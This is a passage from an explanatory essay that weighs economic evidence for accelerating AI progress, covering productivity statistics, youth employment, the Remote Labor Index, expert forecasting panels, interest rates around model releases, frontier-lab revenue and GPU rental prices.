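The J-curve is a plausible account of how companies adopt technology, but it makes the statistics harder to use as a test. Weak productivity is consistent both with a technology that companies are still preparing to use and with one that doesn't help them. To tell which is happening, an outsider needs separate evidence of the hidden investment. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives at typical US firms, found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives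 believed AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they believed.

The other reason is that many people use AI for free. National accounts value goods at their market price, so they count the direct benefit of a free chatbot as zero. Nordhaus thought this problem was small for earlier information technology. Businesses bought 77% of it, and any benefit to them should show up in what they sell. Consumers' purchases came to about 2.5% of GDP. He calculated that if statisticians understated productivity growth in those products by 10 percentage points a year, which he considered an upper bound, they would understate it for the whole economy by only 0.025 points. The correct figure is 0.25 points (10% of 2.5%), which is substantial when productivity grows by 1% or 2% a year. Earlier inventions such as antibiotics and indoor plumbing also brought large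 benefits that the accounts missed, so free services would hide an acceleration only if the missing part is growing faster than it used to.

### Building AI and benefiting from it

AI already visibly affects the US economy through data center construction. Companies spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on the buildings and their equipment. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what GDP would have been without the boom.

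The construction had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output. The gain was about 0.6% including the extra spending by shareholders as stock prices rose during the boom. Both gains are increases in the level of GDP since mid-2024, so the effect on growth in any one year was smaller.

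Furman earlier estimated that data centers and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025. That figure counted the spending itself, while the new simulation subtracts imports and allows for higher interest rates, which discourage other investment such as housing.

Neither figure includes any benefit from using AI. A data center adds to GDP while workers build it, even if nobody ever uses its chips. Furman believes AI has also begun to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs debatable. The construction boom is evidence that companies expect large demand for AI, and it could continue for years without any change in the speed of research.

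### Jobs for young workers

Employment data are more detailed than GDP, so they can show effects on particular occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records for millions of US workers through June 2026. They found no economy-wide loss of jobs, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. The gap has widened steadily since the team first reported it in August 2025, mainly because companies are hiring fewer young people. It is concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces tasks, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

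The researchers do not claim this proves AI is the cause. The gap persists when technology companies are excluded, but it shrinks after accounting for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in government survey data for the summer of 2026, even after including those who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed.

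Evidence from other countries is just as mixed:

- In Germany, the ifo Institute found that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14% since 2022, while total employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 1.8%. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) contrasts this with an EU-wide analysis that found no disproportionate effect on the young.
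- In France, vacancies have grown more slowly in exposed occupations at every level of experience, according to IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026), so the effect there may not be limited to beginners.
- In Canada, hiring of young people fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI, from 4% to 3.3%, than in jobs that AI could more easily replace, from 3.2% to 3%. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* quotes one of the researchers on other possible causes, including tariffs and immigration.

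AI is probably reducing entry-level hiring in some occupations, but this is weak evidence about whether AI development is accelerating. Even if models stopped improving, this effect could keep growing for years as more companies adopted existing models.

### The Remote Labor Index

A direct test of paid work shows much faster change. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, product design, video animation and data analysis. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. The main score is the percentage of projects that pass.

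In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each passed about 21%.

This is strong evidence that AI can do far more paid work than a year earlier, but weaker evidence of acceleration. The index has existed for only 13 months, so there is no earlier rate of improvement to compare with. A pass-or-fail score can also jump even when models improve steadily. If many AI-made animations fail because of one serious fault, an improvement that removes it can make many of them pass at once.

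Slow growth in measured productivity does not contradict the index. Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, after the latest quarter in the productivity data had ended. On the usual schedule, the first figures for a full quarter with the model will appear around May 2027. Customers also have to start using it. If projects like those in the index make up 5% of all work, AI can do 41% of them, and clients give it a tenth of those, then AI does about 0.2% of all work. Some of the resulting saving goes to writing briefs, checking results and paying for the model.

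### Does steady growth rule out a takeoff?

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years, and the rate stayed about the same as electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers arrived. Some economists infer that AI will also leave it roughly unchanged. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) notes that productivity growth has slowed, from 2.3% a year between 1947 and 2007 to 1.6% since, and expects AI at best to help reverse this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes even Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted a singularity, calling the slowdown a great economic mystery.

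The opposing argument is that growth has accelerated before. Income per person hardly grew for most of history, until the Industrial Revolution brought a lasting acceleration. Hanson has estimated that the world economy took about a thousand years to double under farming and about 15 years under industry. A forecaster in 1700 who relied on the previous 150 years would not have predicted the change. But there have been very few such accelerations, and they are little help in predicting when another might come.

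The two sides disagree mainly about how much human work will remain necessary. If AI made half of all tasks instant and free, people could spend all their time on the other half and at most double total output. Spread over 35 years, that doubling would add about two percentage points a year to growth, and the boost would then end. If AI took over 90% of tasks, output could rise tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. Every technology so far has left people with a large share of the work, which may be why growth has stayed so steady. Those who expect an acceleration think AI could eventually do nearly all of the work. Even if they are right, economic growth could stay near 2% for years after research inside the labs speeds up.

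## Forecasts and financial markets

Growth and productivity statistics record what has already happened, but forecasts and long-term bond prices depend on what people expect, so they can change years before GDP does. Forecasts are also useful afterwards, because they show what people considered normal progress before the results came in.

### Fixing a baseline in advance

Suppose the best score on a test rises from 20% to 50% in a year. Once people know the result, they easily convince themselves that they expected it. A dated forecast prevents this. If informed people had predicted 48%, progress went roughly as expected. If they had predicted 28% and given only a 5% chance to anything above 40%, they were wrong about something worth identifying.

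*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives a pair of tasks in each of five areas, such as video and math. The author thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. If those odds are right, AI should do about one of the five harder tasks. The chance of it doing three or more would be only 6% if the tasks were independent, but they are not quite independent, since one unexpectedly good model could do several of them.

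Forecasters can also describe whole scenarios. A list of indicators from early 2025 describes a slow path and a fast one. On the slow path, AI gains stay limited to self-contained problems with checkable answers. On the fast path, people give agents jobs that take many hours, spending on data centers keeps multiplying, and researchers make about one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models. Some of these signs are ambiguous. Data center spending, for example, would also grow in a bubble. According to the list, the most important sign is how much AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders probably won't be able to see it.

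### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the most systematic record of expectations, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts and the general public. The experts in the institute's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The survey also included 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

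Panelists forecast test scores, hiring, data center capacity and other measurable quantities, often for the end of the current or next year and for 2030 and 2040. They also explain their reasoning. In Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, METR's Ajeya Cotra calls this a promising resource because people can later check whose view of the world was right.

The short-term forecasts have often been too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, so the jump was less dramatic than it looks in percentages.

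In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon a model would reach by the end of the year, at a success rate of 80% instead of METR's usual 50%. The record at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

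The panelists' long-term views have moved less. In the same survey, experts rated AI's expected impact by 2040 at 8.06 on a ten-level scale, up from 7.86 nine months earlier. Level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and if so, expected this around 2050. The definition requires AI to outperform a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The panelists decide whether it has been met, so they are partly forecasting their own opinions.

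### Forecasting acceleration itself

In August 2025 METR published a pilot study conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight people with experience in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

The study measured progress by effective compute, which combines gains from larger computers and better methods. If a new model uses twice as much computation and its methods need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow by the same factor within two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If, for illustration, it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have risen a millionfold, and matching that in two years would require it to rise a thousandfold a year. No single test can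 compare models that far apart, so the question relied on a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' economic value.

| Median estimate | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year | above 18% | below 0.5% |

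The pilot's most useful result is that the two groups would nearly agree if they saw AI outperform people on month-long research projects. But they said in advance that success on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would change their views little, because many already expected it by 2027. A high score on day-long tasks therefore gives an outsider little reason to conclude that AI development is taking off.

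Even assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration, the groups disagreed widely about what would happen to society. Superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent extreme effects, while experts generally thought such an acceleration implied artificial general intelligence. METR treats the numbers as no more than suggestive because there were only 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude.

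### Who underestimated progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

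| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
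| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid takeoff: $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the frontier companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. *AI 2027* forecast too little revenue, but events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it described.

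Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters did better over one year. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also about right on RE-Bench, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Whether the FrontierMath result counts as a surprise therefore depends on whose forecast an observer uses.

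### Why a beaten forecast may not mean acceleration

A forecast combines an estimate of the current speed of progress with a guess about the future, and either can be wrong. Todd explains that progress sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress then continued at the newer speed, which exceeded his forecasts without accelerating further.

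Percentage scores can also mislead forecasters. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose the odds of a correct answer quadruple every six months. The score goes from 2% to 8%, 25%, 57%, 84% and 95%. The half-yearly gain grows from 6 points to 32 and then shrinks to 11, although the model improves at a constant rate. A straight line through the first two scores would greatly underestimate the score a year later.

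Revenue can beat forecasts for reasons that have little to do with research, such as companies finding more uses for existing models. Unexpected results on several tests may also have a single cause, such as a new training method, so they are not necessarily independent evidence.

A series of forecasts is more informative than a single forecast. If progress is fast but steady, forecasters should learn the new speed and stop being surprised. Todd reports that his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his two mistakes at the end of 2025. If well-informed people keep raising their forecasts and progress keeps exceeding them by a growing margin, acceleration becomes more likely. LEAP could eventually provide such a series, but it has repeated few questions so far.

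### The interest-rate test

Investors also reveal expectations, and they lose money when they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose watching long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow against their future income. Lenders then have to be offered a higher rate. In the simplest model the real rate is:

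r = ρ + g/σ

Here ρ is impatience, the extent to which people prefer consumption now to consumption later, and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. σ is not the elasticity in Nordhaus's tests. In this equation it measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when interest rates change. Economists usually put it between 0.2 and 2. With ρ at 1%, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% has these effects:

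| σ | Real rate at 2% growth | Real rate at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 21% |
| 1 | 3% | 11% |
| 2 | 2% | 6% |

Even the smallest increase in the table, four percentage points, would be easy to notice. Chow and colleagues considered an even larger change, to growth of 30% a year, which implies a real interest rate of 31% if σ is 1.

These figures assume that investors are certain and that the boom starts now. Suppose instead that growth stays at 2% for ten years and then jumps to 10% for the following 20. With σ at 1, the 30-year real rate would be about 8.3% if investors were sure of this. If they saw a 50% chance of the boom and otherwise expected steady 2% growth, the rate would be 4.7%. With a 10% chance, it would be only 3.3%, barely above the 3% rate without a boom. The effect is so small because people would value their savings most if the boom never came, so bond prices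 mainly reflect that outcome. Investors could therefore take the possibility of a takeoff seriously without much effect on rates.

Expecting human extinction would also raise real interest rates. Someone who expects humanity to be extinct in 20 years has no reason to save for year 30, even for their children. In the equation this acts like greater impatience, so a 1% chance of extinction each year adds about one percentage point to the real rate. An observer therefore could not tell from high rates alone whether investors expect prosperity or extinction. Expecting a disaster that people survive would lower rates, because it makes safe savings more valuable.

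Chow and colleagues compared growth forecasts from up to 89 countries with real interest rates on inflation-linked bonds, and found that higher expected growth went with higher real rates. In the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, growth was also faster after periods of high long-term real rates, although the 10- to 20-year periods overlap and provide few independent cases. Earlier research had found a weak or negative relationship, but it often used short-term rates or cruder measures of inflation.

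### Current rates

The 30-year US real rate was 2.75% on March 31, 2026, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin, one of the three economists behind the test, said this was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still historically normal. He thinks investors who confidently expected growth above 10% would have pushed rates much higher, but an increase in growth to 5% would be hard to detect.

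Long-term rates had risen by about 3.5 percentage points since their pandemic low, but Halperin attributes this mostly to central banks' fight against inflation. AI companies' borrowing may also be raising rates. Meta alone had recently issued about $27 billion in bonds, and such borrowing pushes up rates whether or not the data centers it funds speed up growth.

When they first made the argument in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that low rates meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The case for trusting the market is that anyone who spotted such a mistake could profit by betting against long-term bonds. If the 30-year real rate rose from 2.75% to 5%, for example, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose about half its value. An investor who foresaw the rise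 could profit years before AI changed the economy, as long as other investors came to agree, but might have to wait a long time for that and lose money in the meantime.

If superforecasters and AI researchers both underestimated AI progress over the last 18 months, bond traders, who mostly know less about AI, may have done so too. But the forecasters' errors were mainly about test scores and revenue. Cautious forecasters have so far been right about economic growth, which matters most for interest rates.

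### Bond yields around model releases

A more direct test is whether interest rates move when investors learn something about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell and stayed lower for about six weeks, with an average drop of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. The decline began up to three weeks before the release, possibly because some outside experts already had access to the models.

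Many other events move bond yields, so the economists drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times to see how often similar changes occurred by chance. For the 15 trading days either side of a release, they rarely did (p = 0.039, allowing for the many bonds tested). With a window twice as long, the result was no longer statistically significant.

They then divided the releases by how the median forecast for the arrival of general AI changed around each one on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. In the 17 cases where the forecast date moved earlier, bond yields fell clearly. In the other 13, where it moved later, yields did not change significantly. This makes it more likely that investors were reacting to AI, but the simple growth argument predicts that yields would rise.

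In the simplest model, falling yields mean that investors expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. In that model, each release would have lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Andrews and Farboodi consider this surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. AI may enrich wealthy people, who save much of their gains and buy safe bonds. It may also make US government debt safer by improving public finances, though there was little sign of this in the price of insurance against a US default.

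Björkegren (2025) found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that bond yields fell around releases of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Bond investors probably respond to AI news, but outsiders can't yet tell whether a fall in yields is good or bad news about the pace of AI.

### When faster growth would not raise rates

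Economic theory allows several exceptions to the interest-rate test. One is uncertainty. If AI makes people's future incomes less predictable, they save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. Chow and colleagues represent this by subtracting a term from the equation:

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Var is the variance of consumption growth. A standard deviation of 10 percentage points lowers the rate by half a point if σ is 1 and by two points if σ is 0.5, so uncertainty would have to be very large to cancel the effect of 10% growth. Andrews and Farboodi also found that uncertainty explained little of the movement around model releases.

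The distribution of the gains could matter more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which households compete for wealth before AI arrives, because their wealth will determine how much AI labor they control. This competition raises interest rates to between 10% and 16% before AI has transformed anything. But in a later model by Maresca, AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets and leaves those who set the price of safe bonds relatively poorer, so safe interest rates can fall even as the economy grows faster.

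Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of growth on interest rates depends on the kind of growth. Having more of what people already buy makes each extra dollar less valuable to them. But if growth brings new goods, such as cures for diseases that are now untreatable, money may remain just as valuable to people who are far richer, so they would keep saving. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this exception. In that case, a boom would leave interest rates unchanged, though rates would still rise if people expected extinction.

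### Share prices

Share prices are easier to follow than real interest rates but harder to interpret. A standard formula sets a share's price at next year's payout divided by r − g, where r is the return investors require and g is the growth of payouts. If r is 6% and g is 2%, the share costs 25 times the payout. If AI then raises growth to 10% throughout the economy and σ is 1, the required return also rises by eight points, to 14%, and the share still costs 25 times the payout. If σ is 0.5, the required return rises to 22% and the price falls to about eight times the payout. Faster growth can therefore lower share prices, and fear of extinction would lower them too.

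An essay published in February 2026, written as a memo from June 2028, described a future in which AI had destroyed white-collar jobs and consumer spending. Some observers blamed it for a fall in the stock market. Halperin saw the fall as a sign of how far ahead shareholders look, although he found the essay's economics unconvincing. Andrews and Farboodi, however, found no lasting unusual movement around the 30 model releases in either the S&P 500 or the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several frontier labs use.

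The price of a single company also depends on its share of the market. If investors double their estimate of all future AI profits but halve the share they expect one company to receive, from 40% to 20%, its value stays the same. Nvidia's shares could fall because labs design their own chips, or rise because a competitor's chip fails, without any change in the speed of AI research.

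## AI company revenue and the price of computing

Share prices depend on what investors expect over many years. What customers pay for AI and what AI companies pay to rent chips depend more on present conditions. Todd used both, along with test scores, in his spring 2026 essay on whether AI progress had begun to accelerate.

### Revenue as a benchmark

Todd called revenue his favorite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A lab can train a model to do well on a test, but a company that pays more and more for AI is probably getting more useful work from it. He expects the price to be, if anything, lower than the value of the work, because customers can switch to cheap open models. Revenue also pays for more chips.

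He added up the revenue of the frontier companies, leaving out Google's Gemini because its revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of about eightfold in early 2026. Steady exponential growth would have given the same multiple each time, so growth was accelerating.

AI companies' combined revenue can grow faster each year even if no company's growth rate rises, because the faster-growing companies become a larger part of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company starts with $10 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

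Todd therefore asked what would happen once Anthropic had most of the revenue. If Anthropic kept growing about tenfold a year, revenue growth for the whole field would have accelerated. If it had been growing partly by taking market share from OpenAI, it would have little left to take, and its growth would fall toward OpenAI's.

### New demand or market share

When a customer moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, the two companies' combined revenue stays the same. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that this combined revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. OpenAI's revenue had roughly tripled in a year. Most of Anthropic's growth therefore came from new spending rather than from customers leaving OpenAI. Little of the growth can have come from customers leaving smaller specialist developers, since each of those earned less than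 $1 billion a year.

Anthropic's growth then slowed sharply. The table combines figures from its IPO filings, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. The last column shows how much revenue would grow in a year at each quarter's rate.

| 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth over previous quarter | Equivalent yearly growth |
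|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | 132% | 29-fold |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 144% | 35-fold |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 47% | 4.7-fold |

The third-quarter rate is much closer to OpenAI's usual growth than to tenfold growth, which suggests convergence by Todd's test, though one quarter is weak evidence. But Anthropic expected its annualized revenue to reach $110 billion by the end of the year, according to a person at an investor presentation who was cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*. That would be about 12 times the $9 billion of a year earlier.

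OpenAI's annualized revenue, meanwhile, was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, almost 20% below its target for the quarter, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. If Anthropic meets its forecast and OpenAI stays at $50 billion, their combined revenue will have grown about 5.3-fold in 2026. That is faster than in 2025 but slower than the eightfold pace that Todd saw in the spring.

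A shortage of chips may explain part of the slowdown. Todd had doubted that Anthropic could keep tripling its annualized revenue every quarter, because there weren't enough chips to serve so many customers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that in the third quarter Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones. Anthropic would have had little reason to do that if it had spare chips.

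Anthropic also turned away some business. It told investors that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from distillation, in which developers train their own models on Claude's outputs, and that it had cut this back. Even if it lost all of that revenue, keeping it would have raised growth to less than 60%, far below the previous quarter's 144%.

### How accounting changes the totals

Annualized revenue is an extrapolation. Evans (2026), in *31 June 2026*, explains that Anthropic multiplies its revenue from the last 28 days by 13. For a fast-growing company, the result is much higher than its revenue over the past year. Anthropic ended 2025 with annualized revenue of $9 billion, but its full-year revenue was about $4.6 billion. The method also projects an unusually good month, perhaps after a popular launch, over a whole year.

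Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through cloud providers differently. When a customer pays a provider $100 to use Claude, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. For some such sales, OpenAI records only its own share. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts that share at about 20%. Accounting rules allow both methods, depending on which company is responsible for delivering the service to the customer.

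Evans (2026), in *19 April 2026*, argues that this makes the companies' revenue levels incomparable but leaves their growth comparable. That is true only if partner sales remain a constant share of the total. In this invented example, all the growth comes from partner sales:

| | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sales | $10 billion | $10 billion | 0% |
| Customers' payments through partners | $10 billion | $20 billion | 100% |
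| Revenue, counting partner sales in full | $20 billion | $30 billion | 50% |
| Revenue, counting a 20% share of them | $12 billion | $14 billion | 17% |

Comparing revenue figures that count partner sales differently can exaggerate growth. In late September 2026, media reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $70 billion. OpenAI had told investors that its revenue had grown by 70%, and the reports applied that rate to an August figure of $40 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). Documents for investors later put the total at about $50 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the higher figure had counted partner sales in full to make comparison with Anthropic easier. Comparing $70 billion with August's $40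 billion would have shown growth of 75% in under two months, when it was really about 25%.

However, accounting does not explain Anthropic's lead. A source familiar with the company's finances told Axios that switching to OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's revenue by only about 6% to 10% (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026).

### Flat revenue and better models

OpenAI released GPT-6 in September and GPT-6.2 later in the fall, yet its revenue was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier. Lower prices are one possible reason. OpenAI had cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that usage rose as a result, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Across the market, the effective price firms paid per token fell by 41% between March and September, according to Roytburg's *The latest 'crack in the thesis'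 for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026). After a price cut of that size, a company has to sell about 70% more tokens to keep its revenue constant.

A lab's revenue can also stall while its models improve if a competitor's models improve more, because customers compare a model with its rivals as well as its predecessor. According to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's share of business spending on the two companies rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after the GPT-6 launch, then fell to the mid-30s as GPT-6.2 disappointed customers. The data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, so they may not represent large corporate contracts.

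OpenAI had also canceled the launch of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. A lab earns nothing from customers on a model it withholds, even if its researchers use that model every day. Two months of flat revenue at one company are therefore weak evidence against an acceleration in research.

Revenue can also accelerate when research does not. A small improvement can bring in many customers if it makes a product reliable enough to use, and revenue can keep growing as others adopt it. You and Bye suggest that the 2026 surge came from coding agents, which became good enough for many more customers around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. OpenAI had a similar surge with ChatGPT. It earned $28 million in 2022 and reached an annualized $1 billion in 2023, after which its growth slowed to threefold in 2024. A series of such surges,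 each following a new capability, would be better evidence of sustained progress than one.

### Why better models should raise chip rents

Todd's other financial signal is the price of renting chips. Suppose a model on one chip does work worth $3 an hour, and the chip rents for $2. If a better model does work worth $10 an hour on the same chip, many more companies will want chips at $2. Manufacturers can't expand production quickly, so renters bid up the price, potentially to nearly $10.

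Todd estimated that an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. He thought the rent might rise toward typical US white-collar pay, about $50 an hour, if AI could fully replace a remote office worker. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, the podcaster Dwarkesh similarly reasons that an H100 able to run a human-level software engineer should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the market price.

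Both estimates assume additional AI workers would remain valuable. With millions of extra engineers, the last one hired might do fairly trivial work, and the rent would reflect the value of that work. Todd thinks chips are too scarce for this to happen soon, since all the world's AI chips could run only about 100 million workers with GPT-5's abilities. Dwarkesh adds that economists generally don't expect skilled immigration to lower wages in the long run, though he concedes AI could arrive too fast for this to hold.

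The prediction also depends on supply. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet that a group of metals would become more expensive over the next decade. He lost, partly because people found ways to use less of scarce materials. Dwarkesh thinks the supply of AI chips is less flexible than the supply of metals. He attributes its roughly threefold yearly growth to better chips (1.4-fold), new factories (1.2-fold) and AI's growing share of advanced chip production (1.8-fold). He expects that share to approach its limit by the end of 2027.

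Better algorithms make chip rents harder to interpret because they reduce the number of chips a task needs. If a new method halves the computation per task and customers respond by buying 50% more tasks, demand for chips falls by a quarter. Rents could therefore fall during rapid algorithmic progress, unless customers use the better models for much more work.

### Where rental prices stand

Todd wrote that the price of computing had historically fallen by about 30% a year. One H100 price index quoted in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) fell at a similar rate, from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, or 29% a year. But in the four months before Todd's essay, prices rose by 30%. On the old trend they would have fallen by about 11%, so they ended roughly 46% above that trend.

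The table's one-year contract prices are from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), and its prices for the newer B300 chip are from The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The posted prices are from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), and their medians can shift when the mix of providers and chips changes.

| Price per chip-hour | Earlier | Later |
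|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) |
| B300 | $4.55 (November 2025) | $7.19 (November 2026) |
| Chips introduced since 2024, posted price | $2.12 (October 2024) | $5.45 (November 2026) |
| Chips from 2020 to 2023, posted price | $1.35 (October 2024) | $1.60 (November 2026) |
| Older chips, posted price | $1.77 (October 2024) | $1.06 (November 2026) |

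Prices have recently begun to ease. SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for B300 and related GB300 chips fell by 10% in November, the first monthly fall for many contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. SpaceX, which rents out chips on a large scale, cut rates for smaller customers by 20% to 35%, as Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. But Elon Musk, its chief executive, said prices were still rising significantly for large, well-connected groups of chips. Labs need these groups to train their biggest models, so a general price index can fall while the labs' costs rise.

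Different indices also give different prices for the same chip. In mid-October, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Amazon was charging $5.97 for capacity booked in advance. Comparing a figure from one index with a later figure from another can make the price seem to have changed when it hasn't.

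SemiAnalysis, which sells price data and helps arrange some rentals, says that posted prices often lag private contract prices. Providers usually keep their on-demand price fixed for long periods, so the share of chips in use is a quicker sign of demand.

### Is it just a shortage?

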